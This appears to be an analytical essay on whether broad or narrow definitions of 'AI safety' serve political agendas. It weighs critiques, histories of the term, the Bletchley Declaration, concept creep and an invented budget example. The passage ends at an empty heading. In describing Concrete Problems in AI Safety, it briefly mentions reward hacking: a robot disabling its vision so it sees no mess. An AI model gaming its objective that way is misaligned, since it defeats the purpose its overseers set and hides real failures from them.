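# Does a broad definition of "AI safety" serve political agendas? The critiques, the replies and the evidence

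## What "AI safety" has meant and what the critics object to

AI safety is a field of research, and since 2023 also a branch of government policy, that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). People disagree about which harms the term covers. Some use it to mean preventing catastrophes, including human extinction. Others also include biased lending, disinformation and the ethnic mix of people in AI-generated images. The journalist Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that some in the industry worried the term would lose its force as it expanded to cover contested social questions.

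In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that the boundaries of a field such as AI safety affect who works with whom, which research gets taken seriously and whom governments treat as experts.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who largely introduced the term, meant it to cover some futures in which people survive, which could include living under a totalitarian regime that lasted forever. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that all humans die, but usage varies. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, uses "existential risk" for extinction alone. He explained in a 2020 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, that people can agree more easily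 on whether humans still exist than on which other outcomes would be as bad.

Social harms are harms that fall short of a single catastrophe, such as discrimination, disinformation, loss of privacy and job loss. A lending model that rejects creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group is an example. AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability, transparency and power. Its researchers would typically study questions such as why that model discriminates. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks that AI ethics and AI safety differ mostly in emphasis, though he distinguishes AI safety by its attention to existential risk.

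A broad definition of "AI safety" covers social harms as well as catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favour one, include any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI systems. Under their definition, the study of the lending model is AI safety research. Work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on justice for people whom a system has already injured, is still excluded because it does not aim to reduce harm.

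A narrow definition restricts the term to catastrophic or existential risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2024 example in which David Dalrymple and his co-authors describe "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that advanced systems threaten human survival or permanently disempower humanity. A definition this narrow excludes the lending model and car crashes. Critch recalled hearing colleagues say that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety".

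Many people hold both definitions at once. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people believe they apply from the one that guides what they do, and suspect that many safety researchers would accept the broad definition while working by the narrow one. They found both definitions in a single Wikipedia article, which defined the field in terms of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that it was particularly concerned with existential risk.

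### Bundling in a word, an institution or a campaign

Bundling means grouping different harms together, whether in a definition or elsewhere. US Vice President Kamala Harris bundled harms in a definition on 1 November 2023, when she asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats against individuals and communities. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) quotes the speech.

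An institution's safety work can include whatever its officials take "safety" to mean. Albergotti reported that the US AI Safety Institute had a mandate ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills, and that Google had moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. Much of his objection is to grouping different issues together in this way. He asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also policing discrimination, retraining laid-off workers and cutting carbon emissions.

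Advocates can campaign against several harms together and still name each one separately, as Anthony Aguirre does. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation long concerned with existential risk. In 2024 he told Albergotti that it was better to be precise, and that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. In a later essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, he argues against races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, all of which he sees as concentrating power and undermining human agency.

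Critch did much the same in 2020. He wanted a separate term for preventing extinction but warned people who worry about extinction not to get angry with those who worry about unfair loans. He said that computer scientists had only just begun to admit their research could do damage, and that quarrels among the people who raised such concerns would slow that change. An argument against a broad definition is therefore not in itself an argument against a shared institution or a common campaign, although critics often move directly from one to the other.

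### Who widened the word

David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute and a long-standing member of the community that worries about existential risk, blames his own community for broadening the term "AI safety". He says its members adopted the term around 2015 and stretched it to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, in order to make their concern respectable. He says they later popularised "existential safety" to counter the broadening they had found useful a few years before. His main evidence is a paper from June 2016.

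*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed machine-learning systems. It illustrates five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (a side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose). It might have too few chances to ask people whether a stray object is rubbish or somebody's phone (the problem of scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies (unsafe exploration), and habits learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

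"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not require a belief in superintelligent machines. It says that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" and that doing so could make discussion needlessly speculative. Critch said in his interview that the paper still reads perfectly well if you pretend that existential risk is ridiculous. The paper therefore does widen the meaning of "safety" in the way Krueger describes, from world-ending machines down to broken vases. People close to the existential-risk community were also involved in it. The Future of Life Institute had given one author, Paul Christiano, a grant, and the acknowledgements thank Krueger for feedback.

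The motive is harder to establish. The paper's stated reason for avoiding extreme scenarios is precision. Critch supports Krueger in part, recalling that people worried about extinction used "AI safety" as a "euphemism" in those years, but the two are co-authors, so his support is hardly independent. A euphemism also differs slightly from a wider definition, because the public heard a broad term while the speakers still meant something narrow. In Krueger's favour, he is describing a manoeuvre by his own side.

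His account also explains only part of the term's present breadth, because Amodei and colleagues did not include fairness among their five problems. They wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but were discussing "another class of problem". Near the end of the paper, however, they listed privacy, fairness and the rest under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". The paper can therefore be quoted on either side of the question of whether "safety" included social harms in 2016.

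By 2020, fairness, accountability and transparency were more often placed outside AI safety. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) observed that these topics mostly posed no direct danger to people's bodies or property and were "thus not often considered AI safety problems". The narrow use of "AI safety", for work on existential or long-term risk, also survived. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post prompted by Critch's interview, acknowledges that its author had blurred safety and existential safety. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still describes the field as one that "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like breadth, and treats *Concrete Problems* as its landmark paper. Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis calls "AI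 safety" the most common term, until recently, for technical work against existential risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for well over a decade, suspects different people. He told Albergotti that most researchers on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and that his "guess" was that this faction was trying to broaden any word that described work against extinction, in order to stop that work. There is some support for the claim that they were scornful. Häggström expected to find AI ethicists and AI safety researchers accusing each other equally of stealing attention, but found that the calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

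There is also evidence that people concerned with social harms pressed for a broader definition in 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the government that year for an "expansive" definition. In July, Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the society around it. They presented this as the way to limit both "current and potential dangers", which suggests that they did not aim to end work on the potential ones. In November, Lazar helped to organise a Stanford meeting that, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, instead criticised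 Harris for anchoring policy to "safe AI" at all. A faction trying to take over the term would not have been so divided over whether it wanted it. None of these documents supports the motive that Yudkowsky guessed at.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, denied that the definition had been widened. Foundational work on AI safety "always included a broad definition", she told Albergotti. On her account, academic researchers began this work, trust and safety teams at technology companies built on it, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, announced in late 2023, departed from it by trying to narrow safety to technical questions about future advanced systems. Nelson is right about American policy, as Harris's speech confirms, but "always" is difficult to reconcile with Critch and Krueger's remark of 2020 or with her own July 2023 article with Lazar. That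 article called AI safety a "young research program" in which companies were investing even as they cut their trust and safety teams. It presented the two fields as competing for companies' money, but eight months later Nelson described trust and safety work as one of the origins of AI safety.

Nelson's account of Britain does not match the British texts either. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) cites the government's discussion paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit, which lists three categories: misuse, loss of control, and societal harms, including bias and labour-market disruption. A 2024 document from the institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) includes biased outputs and systemic discrimination among "safety-relevant properties". But Nelson may have meant the work the institute's staff would actually do, which could differ from what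 these documents list.

Fearnley and Habli give a fourth history, one of concept creep, the gradual widening of a harm-related concept to new kinds of case and to milder ones. Their baseline is the engineering discipline of safety science, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Against that baseline, systemic injustice and existential risk are both additions to "safety", and harm to users' emotional wellbeing is a milder case of something the engineers already counted. Whether a use counts as creep depends on the baseline, and the people who first used the phrase "AI safety" may never have meant it in the engineers' sense. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* credits the phrase to Roman Yampolskiy and a 2011 paper that proposed replacing machine ethics with safety engineering, but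 this is an advocacy group's award page and so a weak source. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that the narrow definition is as old as the phrase, but they cite a mission statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group influential in the field's beginnings, rather than a dated first use.

Together, the documents suggest that different people broadened the term "AI safety" on two occasions. Around 2015 and 2016, researchers, some of them worried about extinction, extended it to ordinary accidents. In 2023, officials and scholars of social harm extended it to discrimination, labour and democracy. *Concrete Problems* had listed discrimination and the economic consequences of machine learning as related problems, but not democracy. The narrow sense stayed in use throughout. If this account is right, neither side can claim the term on the grounds of having used it first.

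### The three charges

One charge is that grouping different problems under "AI safety" hides a factual disagreement. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, preventing it is a waste of money rather than one of the most important things to do. Yet she and Yudkowsky could both endorse a policy of "AI safety" without having to argue the point. This complaint comes chiefly from existential-risk researchers who want a narrower term or a new one. Yudkowsky wants different names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly, because he thinks different problems need different thinking. Even Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took leave to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI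 safety" were more or less synonymous.

Another charge is that bundling carries disputed values into policy under a word that nobody opposes. Critics on the right press this charge hardest, and they see the bundling as control of speech. Mike Solana, an investor and a frequent critic of content moderation, told Albergotti that there was an obvious difference between the survival of civilisation and the number of women in headscarves in generated pictures of car mechanics. An attendee at a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee had a more tactical worry, that including content moderation would make conservatives see work against bioweapons as "woke AI" too. The complaint also comes from outside the right. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, objected that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the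 sun". The presence of values is not enough to support the charge, though, because engineers make value judgements whenever they decide what level of risk is acceptable, as Fearnley and Habli note. The critics need to show that the broad definition brings in values on which citizens are divided, and that it lets supporters of those values avoid defending them.

The last charge is that the broad definition benefits particular groups, though critics disagree about which ones. Solana thinks the confusion is "purposeful" and benefits people preoccupied with diversity. Yudkowsky suspects that it benefits bias researchers. Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology interests have used AI safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. If so, the broad definition has helped its opponents.

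Critics on the left mostly object to the narrow definition and the people who promote it. Some see the focus on existential risk as a distraction. Jack Stilgoe complains that existential risk "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", and a few writers suggest that the focus on it is meant to distract. Others see an ideology behind it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the field's culture to cybernetics and transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group transhumanism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority) into a single ideology they call TESCREAL.

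These accusations need different kinds of evidence. Solana and Yudkowsky allege intent, so their claims need evidence of what the people who broadened the term were trying to do. Krueger's claim about the Trump administration needs only evidence of effect, because opponents can exploit a broad definition regardless of why it was adopted.

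## Arguments over a broad or a narrow definition

A definition can do harm even if nobody chose it for a bad reason. In a March 2024 article, Albergotti collected four arguments for keeping extinction separate from social harms, and none of them depends on anyone having had bad motives for broadening "AI safety".

### The case for separation

Yudkowsky argues that different problems need different thinking, and his two examples, extinction and unfair lending, do call for different methods. An auditor who suspects a bank's lending model of unfairness can compare thousands of its decisions across groups of applicants, but nobody can study extinction by comparing thousands of past cases. Still, one word can cover problems that need different methods. "Medicine" covers both broken legs and depression, which doctors treat differently. Yudkowsky would also need to show that a shared word leads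 people to use the wrong methods, and the article contains no example of this.

Aguirre's preference for precise names is easier to accept, since people worried about deepfakes would only have to say so. He guessed that "safety" might already be as broad as it will get, and that people would start using other adjectives. But his advice counts against every umbrella term, including narrow ones such as "existential risk", which can mean everyone's death or a permanent dictatorship. A world government strong enough to prevent the first might make the second more likely.

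Albergotti's own argument is that no single agency, organisation or profession could attend to every effect of AI, which is why he draws a comparison with the US workplace safety agency. That agency can leave discrimination alone partly because another federal body, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, deals with it. The comparison therefore supports dividing the work, provided that somebody takes on each harm, but it does not settle what the work should be called. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, combines a broad definition with divided work. It defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes, and calls for thresholds of acceptable risk specific to each sector.

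The remaining argument is that including political topics endangers work on unpolitical ones. When Google's Gemini model depicted America's founding fathers as Black, advocates of AI safety worried that the ridicule would hurt their whole movement. Albergotti concludes that the people who guard against bioweapons should not also be responsible for the diversity of generated images. Nelson replied that the American definition covered young people's mental health, fraud against older consumers and the surveillance of workers, which "all have some bipartisan support". So some social harms divide voters much less than Albergotti's example does. Preventing extinction is also political, because government limits on training large models would cost powerful companies money. Still, the argument is a prediction about how politicians will react, so what governments later did with their safety institutes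 is better evidence than anyone's choice of examples.

All four arguments are easier to accept if the narrow definition is the neutral one, but the history of car safety gives a reason to doubt that it is. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts that the American car industry once summed up road safety as "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement". Engineering meant road design, while education and enforcement were aimed at improving drivers. The industry left out car design, the one thing it controlled, until Ralph Nader's book on the subject brought vehicles into the definition.

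In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI companies. Leading developers have frameworks that set out when they would hold back a model. Most of these cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Silva infers that the scope of "safety" decides whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. The omission alone does not prove this, because a company might leave out discrimination on the grounds that civil-rights law already covers it. But the narrow definition still has to be defended on grounds other than that it covers fewer harms.

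### What the governments signed at Bletchley

Tasioulas was less hostile to a broad definition than Fearnley and Habli make him sound. They group him with Albergotti and quote only his opening complaint, that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park had stretched "safety" to nearly all values. In his full comment, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), he went on to hope that governments had in effect recognised the existential-risk framing as "unduly restrictive if not also deeply misleading". He also considered two less flattering explanations, that the framing had been a publicity move from the start, or that the organisers wanted a politically neutral notion under which different factions could gather.

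His complaint is also only partly accurate about the text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories mention the UN Sustainable Development Goals, but as something AI could help achieve. They list safety as one item among those that need "to be addressed", beside fairness, privacy, accountability and bias mitigation, so they were not using "safety" to mean all of these. They associate "particular safety risks" with the most capable models and name misuse and loss of control. But they open by asking for AI that is "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which does use the word more broadly.

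Brent Mittelstadt, another Oxford professor commenting that day, complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. The two men could disagree so completely because the governments gave the summit a broad statement of values but a much narrower programme of work. The bundling of issues came mostly from the summit itself rather than from the word "safety".

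An article in The Conversation, which repeats much of Tasioulas's wording, makes a better objection than the one about stretching. It calls the declaration's list "highly unstructured", since privacy is part of human rights and ethics surely includes fairness. More importantly, the governments did not say how to interpret these values or which should come first when they conflict. The article also warns that the theme of "safety" can make regulation look like a technical problem for experts in industry and government, when the public ought to decide how to rank the values.

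### Concept creep, step by step

Fearnley and Habli, who work on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, try to describe the widening of "safety" without taking a side. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 to explain how words such as "trauma" and "bullying" had broadened in meaning. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. Its meaning later expanded horizontally, to new kinds of case such as adults shunning a colleague or people intimidating each other online, and vertically, to milder cases such as a single unkind act or an unintended one.

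Fearnley and Habli use safety science's definition of safety as their baseline for judging concept creep. They chose the field because many researchers present AI safety as an extension of it, international engineering standards build on its definition, and its practitioners broadly agree on what "safety" means. The field defines safety as the absence of unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and what counts as acceptable varies by industry. Harm to health has usually meant bodily injury or severe psychological damage.

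They then compare current uses of "safety" with this baseline. A robot arm that breaks a worker's wrist has always been a safety problem. A hiring model that discriminates by race is a case of horizontal creep, because unjust treatment is a different kind of harm from injury. A chatbot that leaves its users anxious is a case of vertical creep, because anxiety is a milder form of the psychological damage that engineers already recognised.

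Existential risk is as much a case of horizontal creep as systemic injustice is, if the baseline is the ordinary engineering sense of "safety". Anyone who uses that sense to exclude unfair lending must therefore also give up a large part of the narrow definition. Albergotti's comparison with workplace safety has this problem, because an agency that protects workers from physical harm is not responsible for preventing the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

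Fearnley and Habli's classification of existential risk as a new kind of harm is less convincing for extinction than for other existential risks. Everybody's death is a harm to human health, so extinction risk differs from an industrial accident in its scale and in how speculative the hazard is. Their reason for the classification is that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. That reason applies to a future in which people survive under the control of machines, but not to one in which the machines kill them.

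Technical work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, fits poorly with the engineers' sense of safety in another way. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that AI developers treat a system as safe when it works as intended. Safety engineers know that a system can meet a well-meant specification exactly and still hurt people if it runs in conditions nobody foresaw. The paper concludes that alignment, as AI researchers define it, is not even a subset of safety.

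As an alternative to the charge of a political agenda, Fearnley and Habli propose that "safety" widened because the technology's capabilities did. Older control systems followed fixed rules inside closed plants and could do only a few kinds of damage, whereas a chatbot can talk to millions of people and adapt to each of them. This explanation accounts well for the inclusion of emotional wellbeing but poorly for that of existential risk, which people were discussing as AI safety long before anyone had built a system that could plausibly cause it. Fearnley and Habli also accept that political actors sometimes broaden a concept to make an issue seem more serious, and they call the scope of AI safety "inherently political".

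Some supporters of a broad definition see two benefits in it. The first is that people who assess a system's risks would look beyond its data and code to the people and institutions around it, and might notice how different harms interact. The second concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry began writing them more than sixty years ago. If "safe" can refer to injury, discrimination or distress, anyone writing a safety case would have to state which of these the evidence rules out, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

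Fearnley and Habli list several drawbacks of a broad definition, including quarrels between factions, an overloaded discipline and a concept that becomes "operationally meaningless" because everything is a safety issue. They add that a vague concept makes it easier to present ordinary capability gains as safety gains, a practice known as safetywashing. They do not say whether the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and the answer probably depends on where people use the term. A regulator can send back a safety case that fails to specify its harms, but nobody has that power over a speech, so the clarity that Fearnley and Habli hope for would be missing from the political uses that critics complain about most.

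### Two officials and $100 million

A vague use of "AI safety" can hide disagreements about how likely different harms are and how bad they would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two officials, Park and Quinn, both tell the public that AI safety is a priority. They must divide $100 million between research to prevent extinction and audits to prevent unfair loan refusals. Park thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone and considers 1,000 unfair refusals as bad as one death. Quinn puts the chance at 0.001% and considers 100 unfair refusals as bad as one death.

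To keep the example simple, let them agree about what money can buy. Each doubling of the research budget removes one ten-thousandth of the extinction risk, and each doubling of the audit budget prevents 200,000 unfair refusals. If *p* is an official's probability of extinction and the world has 8 billion people, a doubling of the research budget prevents

*E* = *p* × 8 billion ÷ 10,000 = 800,000*p* expected deaths.

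If the official considers *w* refusals as bad as one death, doubling the audit budget is worth as much as preventing *L* = 200,000 ÷ *w* deaths. If each doubling of a budget brings the same benefit as the previous one, the best share for extinction research is *E* ÷ (*E* + *L*).

For Park, *E* is 40,000 and *L* is 200, so almost all the money should go to extinction research. For Quinn, *E* is 8 and *L* is 2,000, so almost all of it should go to the audits. The table gives each official's preferred spending on extinction research, first with their real opinions and then with one or both disagreements removed.

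| Invented case | Park | Quinn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about both the probability and the weights | $99.5m | $0.4m | $99.1m |
| They agree that a death is as bad as 1,000 refusals, but disagree about the probability | $99.5m | $3.8m | $95.7m |
| They agree on a probability of 0.1%, but disagree about the weights | $80.0m | $28.6m | $51.4m |
| They agree on 0.1% and on 1,000 refusals | $80.0m | $80.0m | $0 |

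Park and Quinn could have made identical speeches about AI safety for years. Once each has to write down two figures, they find that they disagree about almost the whole budget, and they can find out why. Their disagreement about probability is one of fact, and better evidence about AI systems might reduce it. If the evidence brought them both to 0.1%, they would still be $51.4 million apart, because they also disagree about how many refused loans are as bad as a death. That is a question of value, which no experiment on an AI system could settle. In a democracy, the officials ought to defend their weights in public instead of leaving them implicit in the word "safety".

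Separating how bad extinction would be from how likely it is also helps with arguments that combine the two. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about present dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that once everyone is extinct, other issues cease to matter. Quinn could agree with that and still spend $99.6 million on the audits, because Quinn's doubt is about the likelihood of extinction, which Tegmark's remark doesn't address.

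A narrow definition of "AI safety" would still hide disagreements about the size of the danger. Suppose the term means only the prevention of extinction, and the treasury will spend up to $10 million to prevent one expected death. Two officials, Park and Quinn, must vote on raising the research budget from $50 million to $100 million. Park estimates that the increase would cost $1,250 for each death prevented, and Quinn estimates $6.25 million. Both figures are below the limit, so both officials vote in favour. An observer would conclude that they agree about AI safety, although one thinks the danger is 5,000 times greater than the other does. Their disagreement would show only in a vote on something much more expensive. If halting the training of large models would halve the risk at a cost of $1 trillion, Quinn would value the halt at $400 billion and vote against it, while Park would value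 it at far more than its cost and vote for it.

A narrow label can also hide differences in values. If Quinn were a longtermist who counted 40 trillion future people among the victims of extinction, Quinn's *E* would rise from 8 to 40,000, the same as Park's. The two officials would then be equally enthusiastic about preventing extinction, but they would disagree about the facts by a factor of 5,000 and about the value of future lives by the same factor. No one could detect either disagreement from their votes on research.

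The example therefore supports Aguirre's advice more than Yudkowsky's. The disagreement became visible because each harm had its own budget line, with a stated probability and weight. Officials could require such budget lines under a broad definition, and a narrow definition would not guarantee them.

Some supporters of a broad agenda would reply that Park and Quinn need not settle their quarrel. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that societies may never agree on the probability of extinction but can still agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds a large overlap in the outcomes the different camps want, despite past conflict over priorities. This is a good reason to begin with measures both officials support. It helps much less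 in deciding how to spend the remaining money, and in the example the officials disagree about nearly all of it.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's defence of a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the most systematic argument for a broad definition. They use conceptual engineering, which means asking which meaning of a word would serve its purposes best instead of which meaning it has. They compare three candidates:

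- **The Safety Conception** is their own broad definition, which covers all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and nothing else.
- **The Catastrophic Conception** is a narrow definition, on which the field exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harms from future systems.
- **The Engineering Conception** treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. It restricts the methods that researchers may use, such as identifying hazards and analysing how likely they are, and it places no limit on the kinds of harm that they may study.

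In their view, a definition of AI safety should explain why the research programmes that everyone regards as typical of AI safety belong to one field, and it should help to reduce the harm that AI does.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Safety Conception best serves the explanatory purpose. Philosophers who ask whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power have little in common with engineers who build software to detect unusual inputs, except that both want to prevent harm from AI. The Engineering Conception leaves out the philosophers, and the Catastrophic Conception leaves out much of the engineers' work, since most technical research in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. Any other narrower definition would also separate problems that belong together. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making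 instructions for the same reason, because its training data contained examples of both. Any definition broader than the Safety Conception would admit research that does not aim to reduce harm, and the field would no longer have a common aim.

The hate-speech example is a partial answer to Yudkowsky, because people can use the same techniques, such as filtering training data and testing a model with hostile prompts, against some social harms and some catastrophic ones. But this overlap doesn't show that all harms from AI form a useful field. Shipwrecks and low pay for sailors are both harms from shipping, but few people would want a single discipline for them. How far AI resembles shipping depends on how many of its harms share causes or remedies, which is an empirical question rather than a matter of definition.

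To compare the definitions in practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each built around one definition. In the Safe Scenario, researchers rank projects by how much harm each is expected to prevent, and governments choose experts to consult by how much they know about preventing harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, researchers automatically give low priority to projects on present or smaller harms, and governments do not hear from experts on those harms. In the Engineering Scenario, the same happens to projects that do not use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the Safe Scenario to prevent more harm than the other two, because in those a worthwhile project could lose out for a reason other than its merits.

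They raise two further objections to the Catastrophic Scenario. First, a developer could talk at length about the safety of future systems while resisting rules for the products it sells now, much as the car industry talked about drivers and roads. Second, the Catastrophic Scenario would encourage gatekeeping. If two papers reported the same experiment on a current model, but only one included a sentence saying that the lesson should carry over to more powerful systems, only that paper would count as AI safety research. The people who add such a sentence are mostly those who already hold the catastrophic view.

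That last objection also applies, in a weaker form, to the Safety Conception, because it defines the field by what researchers aim at. If one team tests a model's reliability to prevent harm and another runs the same test to sell a better product, only the first is doing AI safety research by this definition. The broad definition requires a much less speculative aim, though, which counts in its favour.

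Someone worried about extinction might object that the Safe Scenario would give catastrophes less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that catastrophes would get as much attention as they deserve, because if work on them prevents the most harm, it will rank first anyway. They say in passing that they suspect it will not, in which case they think the Catastrophic Scenario is the more dangerous of the two.

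Beyond changes in vocabulary, they recommend that researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms publish in the same venues, that companies stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders support safety projects that don't mention catastrophe.

### Who ranks the projects

Ranking projects on merit requires a common scale of harm, and Park and Quinn do not have one. Both could work sincerely in the Safe Scenario, ranking projects by expected harm prevented, and their rankings would still be nearly opposite. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank first, but this is also an estimate of expected harm prevented, and they do not derive it from the rest of their argument.

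Their definition places part of the dispute outside the field. In a footnote, they explain that AI safety work assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that people can measure whether it has occurred. Research that questions these assumptions often falls outside AI safety. So a philosopher who asks whether 1,000 refused loans are as bad as a death may not be doing AI safety research, even though the field needs an answer to rank its projects.

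Harding and Kirk-Giannini could fairly reply that someone has to rank harms under any definition. People who adopt a narrow definition do part of that ranking in advance, because they decide, without giving any weights, that no number of unfair refusals could deserve as much of the field's attention as a catastrophe. A broad definition at least includes both kinds of harm, so people can ask how they compare.

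The comparison between scenarios is still less favourable to the broad definition than they suggest. It is true almost by construction that a community that ranks every project correctly will do at least as well as one that must ignore some of them, but a real field ranks projects by the estimates of whoever runs it. With the invented budget, extinction research would receive $0.4 million if Quinn ran a single merged field, and the audits would receive $0.5 million if Park ran it. Two separate fields with $50 million each would satisfy neither official, but they would protect the public if either official were badly wrong.

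Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say little about what happens outside the field they are defining. Under a narrow definition, AI safety researchers would neglect unfair lending, but AI ethics researchers might not. The public loses only if money and access to government follow the label "AI safety" and work under other names gets neither. Harding and Kirk-Giannini believe that boundaries have such effects, and the companies that cut trust and safety teams while investing in AI safety are some evidence for this. If the label does have these effects, AI ethicists have a strong practical reason to want their work to count as AI safety, whatever the philosophical merits of a broad definition.

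### Power and legitimacy

The Safety Conception would not give many of those ethicists everything they want. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out a good deal of research on the ethics of AI, partly to show that their definition is not trivially broad. They exclude questions of legitimate power and of justice for people already harmed, work on how people can challenge an automated decision, and arguments that transparency is valuable in itself. They do include research on harmful concentrations of private power, because its aim is to reduce a harm.

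Suppose a city lets a contractor's AI system decide who receives public housing. The system makes few errors, treats every ethnic group alike and houses people faster than the officials it replaced. But the tenants never agreed to it, the contractor will not explain the system's decisions, and voters cannot remove the contractor. A safety researcher in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's sense might find no harm to reduce, while a philosopher interested in legitimacy would have many objections.

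In their 2023 *Science* editorial, Lazar and Nelson argue for a broader definition of "safety". They write that unchecked digital technologies serve the pursuit of power and profit "at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy", and that making advanced AI safe includes reducing the risks to those values. For the housing system, their sociotechnical approach would mean studying the contract, the appeals process and the balance of power between the contractor and the tenants, as well as the model's error rate.

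Critics charge that broad definitions carry disputed values into policy, and Lazar and Nelson's proposal does contain such values. Nearly everyone endorses democracy and human rights in the abstract, but citizens disagree sharply about what social justice requires. Lazar and Nelson name these values openly and argue that safety ought to include them, so a reader who disagrees knows what to dispute. The charge has more force against an official who adopts their broad vocabulary without giving the argument for it.

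Harding and Kirk-Giannini see their recommendations as continuous with Lazar and Nelson's, and the two pairs do want much the same thing on bias, disinformation and damage to democracy. They differ on questions such as whether the housing system is legitimate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can reply that these questions belong to another discipline, and they allow a single project to belong to several disciplines. But they also want companies to merge their ethics and safety teams. If a company did so and gave the merged team the task of reducing harm, the team could certify the housing system as safe, and nobody at the company would be responsible for asking whether the city should use it.

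## Whether social harms make catastrophe more likely

Many supporters of a broad agenda rely on an empirical claim rather than a definition of "safety". They say that the harms depend on one another, so people who ignore disinformation or job loss will also be worse at preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for example, traced hate speech and bomb-making instructions to the same training data.

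Harms can be linked in several ways. They may share a cause, like the training data in that example. One harm may make another more likely. For example, disinformation might weaken the governments that would have to handle a catastrophe. Or harms may share a remedy, such as a law that requires developers to report every serious incident.

The claim that social harms and catastrophe share a cause is easy to confuse with the claim that one leads to the other. If they only share a cause, reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. For example, a developer who removed the racist abuse from the training data but left the chemistry would have a polite chatbot that could still explain how to build a bomb. But if social harms such as disinformation lead to catastrophe, reducing them also reduces that risk, so even someone who cared only about extinction would have a reason to fight disinformation.

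### How far the remedies overlap

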